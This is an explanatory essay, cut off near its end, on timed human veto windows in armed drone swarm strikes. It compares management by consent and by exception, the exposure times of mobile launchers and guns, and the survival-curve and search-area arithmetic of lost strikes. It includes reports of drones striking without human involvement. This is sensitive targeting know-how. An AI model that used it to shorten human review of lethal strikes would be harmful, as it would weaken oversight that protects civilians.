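# Veto Windows and Fleeting Targets in Drone Swarm Strikes

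## How a veto window works in a drone swarm strike

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share information and divide a task, so that one person can direct the whole group without flying each aircraft. In some armed swarm designs, the software picks a target, announces a strike to the operator, and carries it out unless the operator cancels within a set time. This time is the veto window, written *w*, which runs from the announcement until the strike proceeds.

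Designers limit the time for a veto because an attacker must strike some targets soon, before they move, hide or do harm. These are called time-sensitive or fleeting targets, and the standard example is a missile launcher that fires and drives away. A target's dwell time is how long it stays visible and open to attack. In that time the attacker has to complete the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes LOCAAS, a small American munition that could fly out as far as 70 miles and search an area for launchers that "shoot and scoot". Developers tested it successfully, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high.

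### One strike, second by second

The following strike is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

Eight drones are searching farmland. At second 0, one drone's camera picks up a vehicle pulling out of a tree line. Over the next two seconds, software compares the image with the categories it has learned and labels the vehicle a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 91 per cent. By second 4, the swarm has assigned the nearest drone with a suitable warhead to attack, while another drone keeps its camera on the vehicle. At second 5, the veto window opens, with a length *w* of ten seconds. The operator's screen shows a picture, the label, the score, a map position and a countdown.

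The operator was watching a different feed, so she turns to the alert at second 7 and finds the lorry in the picture by second 9. The tubes on its bed look to her like drainage pipes. If she is sure enough to press cancel at second 13, the strike ends and the drone goes back to searching. If she needs until second 16, she has missed the veto window, which closed at second 15 when the drone began its attack run. A late abort, which cancels an attack after it has begun but before impact, could still save the lorry if the system allows one. Otherwise the drone hits the lorry at second 27, even though she judged it correctly.

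Suppose instead that the label was right and the vehicle really is a launcher, due to drive back under the trees at second 25. With a ten-second window the drone arrives two seconds after it has gone. With a five-second window the drone hits at second 22. More generally, if the machine needs *a* seconds before the announcement and *f* seconds of flight after the window closes, impact comes at

*a* + *w* + *f*

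seconds after detection, and the strike succeeds only if the target stays exposed for longer than that. Here *a* is 5 and *f* is 12. Faster software can shrink *a* and a closer drone can shrink *f*, but *w* is the operator's share, and every second in it is a second in which the target may leave.

A designer can reduce the conflict by letting the drone fly towards the target while the operator decides. If it covers eight of its twelve seconds of flight during the ten-second window, impact comes at second 19, compared with second 17 for a strike with no window. The window therefore delays the strike by only two seconds. The drawback is that the drone is already close to the target when the countdown ends, which leaves four seconds for a late abort.

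Unlike a single drone, a swarm can also require an operator to review several strikes at once. If three drones send strike alerts together, the three ten-second windows run at the same time, and an operator who reviews the alerts one by one has a little over three seconds for each.

### Consent, exception and the meaning of silence

The hypothetical swarm uses management by exception, which means the machine acts unless a human objects in time. Under management by consent, the machine waits until a human approves. The two arrangements give the same outcome when the operator decides promptly, but if she doesn't decide in time, the strike goes ahead under management by exception and not under management by consent.

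| The operator | Management by exception | Management by consent |
|---|---|---|
| judges the target right | Strike proceeds when the window closes | Strike proceeds on approval |
| judges the target wrong in time | Operator cancels the strike | No strike |
| is still judging when time runs out | Strike proceeds | No strike |
| never saw the alert | Strike proceeds | No strike |

Under management by exception, an operator's silence counts as permission. The result is the same whether the operator studied the picture and agreed, was still examining it, or had lost the radio link. A log that records only vetoes would not distinguish these three cases afterwards.

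A designer could keep the same picture, screen and ten-second countdown but have expiry cancel the strike instead, which would be management by consent with a deadline. A slow response would then mean a missed target rather than a possible wrongful strike, one on a person or object that should not have been attacked. The system could also send another request on expiry, or pass the alert to a second operator while the drone circles. American policy has a similarly cautious rule for a related problem, how long an engagement lasts. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls, as Work quotes it, for systems that complete an engagement in the time commanders intend and otherwise end it or go back to the operator. The rule does not cover an operator's silence, but it shows that stopping on expiry is a familiar engineering requirement.

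Jamming gives militaries a reason to let a strike proceed when the veto window expires, even though this is the riskier default. If expiry cancelled the strike, an enemy could protect every target in the area by breaking the radio link. When expiry permits the strike, the attack still goes ahead under jamming, but nobody can veto it.

Public debate mostly uses different terms. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on Ukraine's front line, gives the usual definitions: a system with a human in the loop applies force only with human authorisation, one with a human on the loop acts without authorisation but under a supervisor who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop acts with neither authorisation nor such a supervisor. Management by consent puts the human in the loop. A veto window puts the human on the loop, but so do some systems without a fixed window. Patriot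 and Aegis, the American air-defence systems that Work places in this class, have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. A supervisor can override these modes, but the system does not have to pause for a fixed time before each shot. Someone who knows only that a swarm has a human on the loop therefore cannot tell whether it has a veto window or what *w* is.

Management by exception is attractive largely because it reduces the operator's workload. In *GURU*, a paper on automated control that includes simulated teams of 200 aircraft, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue that one person cannot choose routes, resolve collisions and assign objectives for every aircraft before the situation changes. They would instead have the human set goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions. They also cite field studies in which one person supervised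 100 robots, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), approval suits separate actions with long gaps between decisions, and supervision suits cases where human decisions may be too slow.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, favor requiring human consent. People who supervise automation tend to trust its output and disregard contrary information (automation bias), and having to approve each step keeps them engaged. Cowen and Williams make an exception for when almost no time is available. That exception covers many of the disputed cases, because fleeting targets shorten the available time.

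Requiring human consent can also become a formality. The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video feeds and leaves people to validate them. At the maximum rate, that averages one about every fifty seconds, day and night. Many analysts share the work, but the essay raises the question of when their validation becomes a fiction. A tired analyst who approves a target in one second may exercise no more judgment than one who lets a veto window run out.

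### Where the restricted veto comes from

The idea of a timed veto is older than armed drones. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater robots, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. In the short list that most later writers reproduce, the computer at level 5 (management by consent) carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 (management by exception), it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7, it acts and then informs the human.

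The short list condenses an original three-page table, and the condensing changed level 6. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the table and found that the computer there "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". A window can fail that standard, depending on the person and the task, whereas even a two-second window satisfies the short list's "restricted time". The later wording therefore supports a designer who cites level 6 for a very short window, but the original wording perhaps does not.

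Johnson and colleagues caution that the original table described "a single elemental decisive step". The swarm in the invented strike took at least three steps: it labelled the vehicle, chose the attacker and launched the attack. The operator could veto the launch, but saw the vehicle's label only after the swarm had assigned it. Johnson and colleagues also caution that the table left out any function for stopping the machine, even though level 6 depends on one.

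Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), argues that the scale lacks an important step between levels 6 and 7, and inserts a level 6.5. The gap appears when the veto window *w* becomes so short that the operator of a nominally level 6 system still receives the announcement before the strike but can no longer act on it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the same problem by asking whether an imagined "Weapon B", whose operator has "a very restricted time in which to veto engagement", should count as under human control. It answers that someone must first specify the conditions in which a person is actually able to use the override.

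Cummings and Mitchell tested a level 6 design in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve participants each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, with three participants at each of four levels of computer support. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired by itself once preset rules were met, and a veto box appeared up to thirty seconds before each of those actions. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so if the thirty seconds were mission time, the operator had at most seven or eight real seconds to veto. Occasionally a chat message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to notice the message and stop the attack.

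Operators with the veto boxes understood current events best (though the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance), but they destroyed more wrong targets than operators at the two middle levels. Cummings and Mitchell interpreted this as a sign of automation bias. They concluded that management by exception "may not be a feasible option" when a mistaken action, such as a mistaken weapon release, would have very serious consequences.

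The warning is reasonable, but it rests on little data. Participants wrongly destroyed eight targets in the whole experiment, seven of them under heavy workload, and the differences between levels of support were not statistically significant. Operators with the lowest level of support, a plain text table, also made more of these errors than the middle groups. The experiment does not favour consent either. Under heavy workload, the design that Cummings and Mitchell considered closest to it performed worst overall, mainly because operators kept asking to postpone their strikes. Earlier simulator studies that they review found that consent worked better than manual control, while results for exception were mixed.

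### What is public about swarms in 2026

Several armed swarms now exist, at least as demonstrations, and their makers usually describe the human role in only a few words. In January 2026 the software company Auterion staged a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator controlled three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to the defence news site Army Recognition. TWZ (2026) reported that the American LUCAS attack drone was to receive swarming software called Hivemind, and that a demonstration with a single operator directing the group was planned for the autumn. Palladyne AI, which sells swarm software called SwarmOS, says in a sponsored Breaking Defense article, *Automation vs autonomy* (2026), that humans must stay in the loop for decisions to strike. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the London defence institute RUSI,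 expects near-term gains from a modest capability, a salvo under one operator with some automatic reactions, such as turning back when jammed.

"One operator" can mean that a person must approve each strike, can veto strikes that would otherwise go ahead, or chose every target before take-off. The phrase also gives little information about the software that divides the work. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that software that assigns targets and determines when to strike can itself "select and engage" targets under the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, whatever drone delivers the warhead.

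Other accounts describe strikes in which no human took part in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that, around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed it. If the claim is true, no one could have vetoed the strikes after the drones cut the link. Ukraine officially says it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement. Its Octopus interceptor seems to conflict with that position because, according to The Cipher Brief, it needs no human approval for each intercept, though it attacks other drones and not people.

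A Swedish test of a single drone comes closer to management by exception. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that the aircraft chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) adds that the drone ranked several objects, picked an armoured engineering vehicle and bombed it, while a pilot stood by on a continuous link without intervening. The pilot's inaction does not show whether he checked the choice and agreed with it or let the strike proceed without checking.

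Militaries rarely publish the length of a veto window. Cummings and Mitchell's thirty-second figure comes from a simulator experiment. The best-known figure in current policy debate is five seconds, which ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes as a legal minimum in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

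## How long fleeting targets stay exposed

A veto window of five or thirty seconds may take up most of a target's exposure time or almost none of it. A missile crew that has pressed the launch button will fire within about twenty seconds, while a launcher whose missile needs liquid fuel may stand in the open for forty minutes. Most published dwell times are experts' estimates, press accounts or planning assumptions rather than measurements. They are good enough to sort targets into rough classes but not to set a veto window to the second. The consequences of waiting also depend on whether the target moves while staying in view, hides, or fires.

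### Moving, hiding and firing

Delay usually matters least when the attacker can follow the target as it moves. Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* (2026) describes American military video of forces tracking disguised launchers along the road and then destroying them. An officer quoted by Charter97 (2026) says a self-propelled gun can drive off before a shell arrives, but a drone can chase it and hit it on the move. Against such targets, a ten-second veto window mainly changes where the strike happens, though by then the vehicle may be passing houses or the drone may be short of battery.

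When a target hides, the attacker loses the strike for the time being, and how much that matters depends on what the attacker knows about the hiding place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon estimated that an Iraqi launcher could be five miles from its firing point in ten minutes, which left 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992). In Iran in 2026, by contrast, American and Israeli aircraft waited over some known missile bases and attacked when they detected activity, according to To Vima's *Iran's Underground Missile Cities Have Become One of Its Biggest Vulnerabilities* (2026). If a launcher slips back into a watched tunnel, the attacker has to wait for it to come out again but doesn't have to search from scratch, unless the tunnel has an exit that nobody has found.

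If delay lets the target fire first, a strike comes too late to protect whatever the missile or shell hits. But the launcher is still there and is now easier to find. In The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026), analysts describe satellites detecting the heat of a launch and passing the position to drones and jets while the crew hurries to pack up and hide. A missile launcher therefore has two dwell times. The first runs from leaving cover to firing, when a strike can prevent the launch. The second runs from firing to hiding, when a strike can only prevent later launches.

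### Mobile missile launchers

The best-documented hunt for launchers took place in Iraq in 1991, when American-led forces tried to stop crews from firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Soviet crews often took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND history of such hunts, puts the Iraqi time at under half an hour. The Iraqi crews had learned to work faster during the war against Iran, and coalition planners did not know this.

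After firing, the crews left quickly. Marzolf (2004), in *Time-Critical Targeting*, gives a departure within five minutes, which is a design assumption for the LOCAAS munition rather than an average of observed departures. The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is* puts the time at six minutes, compared with an expected thirty. It adds that news of a launch typically took at least thirty minutes to reach a strike pilot through a command centre in Riyadh and a radar aircraft. With that delay, a launcher that left after six minutes had been on the road for at least twenty-four when the pilot heard of the launch, and no veto window between zero and thirty seconds would have changed that.

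Even pilots who were already overhead rarely managed to attack. The US Air Force's official survey of the war counted 42 sightings, but the crew could see the target well enough to release a weapon in only eight. The RAND history says that the crews saw launchers, while *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a 2026 essay published under the pseudonym Secretary of Defense Rock, says that they saw launches. The passage of the survey reproduced by PBS Frontline fits the essay's account better, since it mentions how far away a launch is visible at night. If the crews did see launches, many of the 34 failures involved a distant flash and are weak evidence of how soon the launcher drove away.

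The same essay describes a flight test from before the war, code-named Touted Gleem. Strike crews who had a launcher's exact coordinates still found it less than half the time, and almost never when its missile was lying flat. Dwell time therefore depends on the sensor. A launcher parked in open desert for half an hour would have been exposed to a nearby drone with a good camera, but for most of that time a jet at several thousand metres could not have detected it.

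The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), a history of Israel's twelve-day campaign in June 2025, reports that armed Israeli drones kept a constant presence over the relevant parts of Iran and struck numerous launchers, some shortly before they were due to fire. It gives no exposure times for these strikes. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026), by the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, calls this arguably the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers at scale. Hoffmann credits continuous drone surveillance and prewar intelligence on bases and dispersal routes.

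The war that began in February 2026 produced more figures, all from analysts and reporters. According to The Irish Times, Iranian crews do as much as they can underground because every minute outside adds to the risk. They load the missile and enter its flight data inside the base, which takes at least an hour. Once outside, a crew may need as little as ten minutes at a site it has prepared and practised on. At a roadside or in a field, levelling the vehicle and redoing calculations can add up to thirty minutes. The final countdown, after the crew has moved away and pressed the button, lasts 15 to 20 seconds, according to Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile defence programme.

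Fuel accounts for much of the remaining variation. A solid-fuelled missile is fuelled at the factory, and Ynet's *Game-changer partnership* says it can launch within minutes of emerging. Crews have to fill a liquid-fuelled missile before launch, which the same report says takes several dozen minutes in the open. Another Ynet report says the missile stands upright for up to forty minutes during fuelling. Globes' *Iran’s underground missile bases immune to attack* gives "a few minutes" between leaving the complex and firing, and doesn't distinguish between the two types.

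These accounts partly conflict. The Irish Times names the Shahab-3 family as the backbone of Iran's medium-range stockpile. Those missiles burn liquid fuel, and crews that spent forty minutes fuelling them outside could not achieve a ten-minute turnaround. Some crews may fuel under cover. Ten minutes may also be a training time that few crews achieve with drones overhead.

Even an exact count of destroyed launchers would not show how long launchers stay exposed, because a launcher can survive by never leaving its tunnel. The available estimates also differ. By early March the Israeli air force said it had destroyed more than 300 launchers. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, then reported that a further week of strikes had hardly changed the number remaining, and that Israeli officials put losses at about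 two-thirds. Secretary of Defense Rock cites a May Washington Post report on a CIA assessment that Iran still had about three-quarters of its pre-war mobile launchers. Repairs and mistaken kills might each explain part of the gap.

### Guns, radars, troops and individuals

Artillery crews in Ukraine used to rely on shoot-and-scoot, firing and then moving before the enemy could hit back. A syndicated news story in the Observer-Reporter, from the third year of the full-scale war, describes a German-made self-propelled howitzer leaving a forest with "only a few minutes" to fire before it had to return to cover. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* reports that some Russian targeting cycles, from finding a gun to hitting it, took three minutes and others took thirty. Three minutes is close to the physical limit, since a shell needs 75 seconds to fly 25 kilometres. These are attack times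 rather than dwell times, but they show how quickly a gun crew had to leave. A crew that left within three minutes would escape nearly every shell, but if it stayed for ten it would escape only the slower cycles.

Small drones have since made the short stop less useful. Trench Art's *Dug In and Camouflaged, Russian Artillery Is 'Quite Hard to Destroy'* (spring 2025) argues that a moving gun now draws drones and that crews survive better by digging in, covering the gun with branches and nets, and staying put. United24 Media's *American Firepower vs Russian Positions* describes a Ukrainian crew doing this with an M109, a vehicle built to fire and drive away. The trend also favours towed guns, which are easier to camouflage, as Ukrainska Pravda's *This gun is like a sniper rifle* (2026) reports. One Ukrainian drone team said it found 44 towed Russian guns along a twelve-mile sector in April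 2025, and in twelve days of that month the team and nearby artillery destroyed eight. A gun in a pit may stay in the same place for days. The difficulty is seeing it and breaking through its cover, and a few seconds of human review make little difference to either.

A gun's crew can have a much shorter dwell time than the gun itself. RUSI notes that crews can often hear a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, approaching and scatter before it hits. The drone can then still destroy the gun, but it is too late to kill the crew.

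Public figures on how long air-defence radar crews transmit are hard to find. Aircraft can locate a radar by its signal, so a crew that switches on only briefly gives them little to work with. *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002) discusses the trouble that mobile air-defence units gave NATO in this way during its 1999 air war (SEAD is the suppression of enemy air defences). A sensor that depends on the signal loses the target when the crew turns the radar off, but a camera can keep it in view, so a swarm with cameras overhead may not have to strike before transmission ends. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's drones marked, monitored and destroyed even S-300 systems, which are long-range Russian-made air defences, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026).

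Serbian ground forces in Kosovo had no obvious deadline either. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) describes small groups that entered villages at night to drive out ethnic Albanians, then dispersed into woods or mixed with civilians. The study gives no dwell time in minutes and presents recognition as the main obstacle. Wide-area radar could detect moving vehicles but could barely distinguish military from civilian ones, while sharper cameras covered only a small area and needed a great deal of human attention. Marzolf adds that some targets sat behind strong air defences, so strike aircraft had to wait for escorts, which were not always available. These delays were far longer than thirty seconds, and a hasty decision would have put the civilians around the target at greater risk.

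The single figure for individuals comes from Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren (2007), who say in *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* that individual terrorists may expose themselves for periods "as brief as a few minutes". The research summary does not explain where the figure comes from, and it is about how to redirect surveillance aircraft, not how long people stay outdoors.

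| Target | Published exposure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scud launcher before firing, Iraq 1991 | Under 30 minutes | *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*: historical account |
| Scud launcher after firing, Iraq 1991 | 5 to 6 minutes | Marzolf: design assumption; The National Interest: magazine account |
| Launchers, Iran 2025 | No figure | Foreign Policy Research Institute: history from open sources |
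| Launcher at a prepared site, Iran 2026 | As little as 10 minutes | The Irish Times: expert interviews |
| Launcher at an improvised site, Iran 2026 | Up to 30 minutes more | The Irish Times: expert interviews |
| Liquid-fuelled missile standing upright, Iran 2026 | Up to 40 minutes | Ynet: press report |
| Missile after the button press, Iran 2026 | 15 to 20 seconds | The Irish Times: one expert |
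| Self-propelled howitzer, Ukraine 2024 | "Only a few minutes" | Observer-Reporter: report from the front |
| Dispersed ground forces, Kosovo 1999 | No figure | Vick and colleagues: study of the campaign |
| Air-defence radar while transmitting | No figure | None found in public accounts |
| Individual | As little as a few minutes | Rhodes and colleagues: no method given |

### Missing targets and cut-off exposures

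Several figures in the table are extremes rather than typical times. "As little as ten minutes" describes a fast crew, and "up to forty" describes a slow procedure. A planner has good reason to use the shortest time, since a weapon that can catch the quickest launcher can also catch slower ones. But that figure is misleading in an argument about veto windows if readers mistake it for an average.

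Observed exposures have a different problem, which is that they overstate how long targets stay in the open. Attackers know only about the targets they saw, and the ones they missed are mostly the brief ones. Suppose that half of all vehicles stay in the open for one minute and half for ten, and that a drone looks at the area at random moments. The drone is ten times as likely to see a ten-minute vehicle as a one-minute vehicle. The true average exposure is 5.5 minutes, but the average among the vehicles the drone sees is about 9.2 minutes.

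Successful strikes have the opposite effect because they cut exposures short. If a launcher leaves a tunnel and a drone destroys it four minutes later, the record shows a four-minute exposure, although the launcher might have stayed out for another thirty minutes. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it shows only that the dwell time was at least four minutes. Standard methods can correct for this, but they need a log of when each target appeared and whether a strike or the target's own departure ended the exposure.

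Misidentified targets also distort estimates of exposure time. Coalition aircraft reported striking about a hundred mobile launchers in 1991. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the Air Force survey's finding that most of them, and possibly all, were decoys or other vehicles and objects. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) also found that Iraq's ability to move or hide damaged launchers made the results of strikes extremely hard to judge. The published version is heavily redacted, and any timings it contained have been removed.

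The public record does not contain a full set of dwell times for any of these targets. Militaries that kept drones over Iran and Ukraine for months probably have enough video to compile better data.

### From an average to a survival curve

Even an accurate average would not show how many strikes would miss because of a veto window. If nine of ten vehicles stay exposed for 20 seconds and one for 27 minutes, their average dwell time is three minutes. The invented strike in the previous section, with its ten-second window, reached its target 27 seconds after detection, so it would hit only one of the ten. If each vehicle stayed for exactly three minutes, the average would be the same, but the strike would hit all ten.

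The survival curve *S(t)* gives the share of targets still exposed *t* seconds after a chosen starting moment. It starts at 1 and can only fall. For the ten vehicles, it drops from 1 to 0.1 at 20 seconds and stays there until the last one leaves. The average dwell time is the area under the whole curve, so one very long exposure can raise it a lot. For a strike that takes *a* + *w* + *f* seconds from detection to impact, only the curve's height at that time matters, *S*(*a* + *w* + *f*).

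Two simple shapes mark out the range of possibilities. If every target stays for a fixed time *D*, the curve is a step:

*S(t)* = 1 while *t* is less than *D*, and 0 afterwards.

Waiting then costs nothing up to the deadline and everything beyond it. If instead the exposure may end at any moment, with the same small chance in every second, the curve falls smoothly:

*S(t)* = e^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the average dwell time. With an average of three minutes, half the targets have gone after about two minutes and five seconds, and only 37 per cent are left at three minutes. Every second of waiting loses some targets, including the first. It also makes no difference how long a target has already been in view: one that has stood in the open for ten minutes is no nearer to leaving than one that has just appeared.

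Real targets fall somewhere between these shapes. A person in a courtyard may step indoors at any moment, which resembles the smooth curve. A launcher crew is closer to a fixed deadline. It has to park, level the vehicle, raise the missile and sometimes fuel it, so it is unlikely to fire in the first minute and very likely to fire soon after the last step. An observer who recognises the steps can estimate how much time is left. However, the crew may abandon the launch and run for cover if it notices a drone, so even this target may leave early.

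The starting moment matters as much as the shape of the curve. Suppose a launcher always stays out for exactly ten minutes. A drone watching the tunnel mouth has all ten minutes, but a drone that passes at a random moment has anywhere from ten minutes to none, and one time in twenty it has less than thirty seconds. Measured from that chance detection, the curve is a straight line, *S(t)* = 1 − *t*/*D*, where *D* is the full exposure time. Late detection therefore makes a predictable target look unpredictable to the operator. In 1991 the clock often started only at launch, so the half hour before launch went unused.

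### Where five to thirty seconds makes a difference

For exposures that may end at any moment, a window of *w* seconds loses a fraction 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*) of the strikes that would otherwise have succeeded. This is because dividing the share of targets still exposed at impact with a window by the share without one gives e^(−*w*/*m*), as the software and flight times cancel out. The table assumes that the drone does not fly closer during the window. If it did, the losses would be smaller.

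| Average exposure | Strikes lost to a 5-second window | Strikes lost to a 30-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 22% | 78% |
| 3 minutes | 3% | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 1% | 5% |
| 40 minutes | 0.2% | 1% |

For targets exposed for only seconds, the veto window can decide whether the strike arrives in time. The invented strike takes 17 seconds with no window and 22 seconds with a five-second window, the shortest under discussion. If every target is exposed for exactly 20 seconds, even that window makes the strike too late for all of them, a worse result than in the table. But the published record contains hardly any targets of this kind. The clearest is a missile in its final countdown, and it is a poor guide because nobody overhead can see the crew press the button. The drone sees only a missile standing on its launcher, which may have been there for many minutes. Vehicles crossing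 a gap between trees, or radars that a swarm can find only while they transmit, may also be exposed this briefly, but without measured times nobody can say how many are.

Targets exposed for minutes include solid-fuelled launchers, Scud launchers after firing, self-propelled guns that leave cover briefly and, on the one available estimate, individuals. A five-second veto window hardly affects strikes on them. A thirty-second window loses about one strike in seven if exposure averages three minutes and its end is unpredictable. It may lose none if the length of exposure is nearly fixed and the drone has watched from the start. The window becomes critical for these targets when earlier steps have used up most of the time, as when a swarm finds a launcher in the last half minute before it drives under a bridge. A faster search or an earlier cue would then save more time than cutting the window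 from thirty seconds to five.

A liquid-fuelled missile or a launcher on rough ground is exposed for tens of minutes, so a veto window anywhere between 5 and 30 seconds barely changes the chance of a hit. The same is true of a dug-in gun, which is a hard target but seldom a fleeting one. A target's short stay in one place also doesn't justify a short window if the swarm can follow it to the next.

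## What each second of waiting costs the strike

A veto window loses the attacker a strike when the target would still have been exposed at impact without the window, but has gone by the time the weapon arrives with it. The survival curve gives the share of targets in that position. With *a* seconds of machine time and *f* seconds of flight, a window of *w* seconds loses

*S*(*a* + *f*) − *S*(*a* + *w* + *f*)

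of all the targets the swarm detects. Dividing this by *S*(*a* + *f*) gives the loss as a fraction of the strikes that would have succeeded with no window. Both measures are correct, but they can be far apart. The same window may lose more than a quarter of the successful strikes and yet only one target in two hundred.

### Exposures that may end at any moment

When exposures end at random, a window of *w* seconds prevents a fraction 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*) of the strikes that would otherwise succeed, where *m* is the average exposure in seconds. Every ten seconds of waiting removes about 8 per cent of the remaining successful strikes if *m* is 120 seconds, and 28 per cent if it is 30 seconds. A thirty-second window therefore removes 22 per cent in the first case and 63 per cent in the second.

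The time the other steps take determines how many targets those percentages represent. In the invented strike from the first section, those steps take 17 seconds. Of 100 targets with an average exposure of 30 seconds, 57 would still be there at impact with no window and 41 with a ten-second window, a loss of 16. With an average exposure of 120 seconds, 87 would still be there with no window and 80 with a ten-second window.

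If the other steps take two minutes and the average exposure is still 30 seconds, fewer than two targets in a hundred remain at impact even with no window. A ten-second window again removes 28 per cent of the successes, but here that is only about one target in two hundred. Halving the other steps to one minute would raise the hits from about two in a hundred to more than thirteen.

Kill chains were usually slow when the veto window was still mostly studied in simulators. Marzolf quotes General John Jumper, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who wanted to cut the response to emerging targets from hours to minutes. A ten-second window would add little to either. As the other steps get faster, more targets are still exposed when the operator has to decide, so more strikes can be lost during the window.

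### Exposures with a deadline

If every target stays for a fixed time *D*, the attacker's slack is *D* − (*a* + *f*). With a dwell time of 60 seconds and other steps that take 40, the slack is 20 seconds. A veto window of up to 20 seconds loses no strikes, but a longer one loses them all. If the other steps took 65 seconds, the strike would fail even without a veto window.

Real deadlines vary, so the slack is smaller than the average suggests. If dwell times are spread evenly between 50 and 70 seconds, the average is still 60, but only a window of ten seconds or less loses no targets. Each additional second loses another 5 per cent of them. A window of 20 seconds, which would lose none if every target stayed for 60 seconds, loses half, and a window of 30 seconds loses them all. A designer who wants to give the operator the slack has to know when the earliest targets leave.

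Late detection can remove all the slack. If the swarm finds these 60-second targets at random moments in their exposure, only a third will still have the 40 seconds a strike needs, so two-thirds of the strikes fail even without a veto window. A ten-second window halves the remaining successes, and a twenty-second window eliminates them.

### When the target drops out of sight

So far a target that leaves has counted as lost, but the attacker can go and look for it. If a vehicle drives off at *v* metres per second in an unknown direction, then *t* seconds after the last sighting it is somewhere inside a circle with an area of

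π(*vt*)².

At 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 0.28 square kilometres after 20 seconds and nine times that, about 2.5 square kilometres, after 60.

Because the search area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, a veto window does the most harm when the search would otherwise start soon after that sighting. A ten-second window that delays the start from 20 seconds to 30 more than doubles the area. A delay from 60 seconds to 70 increases it by 36 per cent, and after ten minutes, another ten seconds add only about 3 per cent.

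A swarm can divide the search among its drones, but the circle where a moving vehicle could be soon grows faster than they can search. If each drone flies at 20 metres per second and films a strip 200 metres wide, it can inspect 0.004 square kilometres a second. Twenty seconds after the last sighting, the circle is growing as fast as seven such drones can search, and a few seconds later it is growing faster than all eight drones in the hypothetical swarm can search. They may still find the vehicle by luck or by guessing its route, but they can no longer check everywhere it could be.

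The circle is an upper limit on the area where the vehicle could be. If the vehicle stays on a single road, it must be within a 600-metre stretch after 20 seconds and a 1.8-kilometre stretch after 60. That length grows in proportion to time, while the circle's area grows with the square of time, though junctions add more road to search. If the driver parks under a roof, the search area stops growing, but a drone may pass directly overhead without detecting the vehicle.

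Marzolf did the same calculation for delays measured in minutes, using LOCAAS, a small munition designed to hunt launchers. Nobody could redirect it after launch, so it had to search for a vehicle that had probably left its firing site. He calculates that a launcher fleeing at 35 miles an hour could be anywhere in 107 square miles (277 square kilometres) ten minutes after it moves off, 427 square miles after twenty minutes and 962 after thirty. At 20 miles an hour, the area is 35 square miles after ten minutes and 140 after twenty.

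Each LOCAAS could search for about fifteen minutes, enough to cover 25 square miles. Against the faster launcher, an attacker would need five munitions after ten minutes, 17 after twenty and 39 after thirty. At the planned price of about $33,000 each, the cost rises from $165,000 to nearly $1.3 million. These numbers are low because they assume that the munitions never search the same ground twice and that the search area stops growing when they arrive. Marzolf points out that the area keeps growing, and he concludes that the munitions have to reach the site before the launcher fires or very soon afterwards.

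That conclusion led him to favour an approach he calls preemptive, which puts weapons over likely firing areas before any target appears. This shortens the strike by minutes, far more time than any veto window under discussion would add. But it works only if intelligence is good enough to predict where the crews will come out.

### Keeping the target in view

None of this searching is necessary if a drone keeps its camera on the target and the weapon can follow a moving vehicle.

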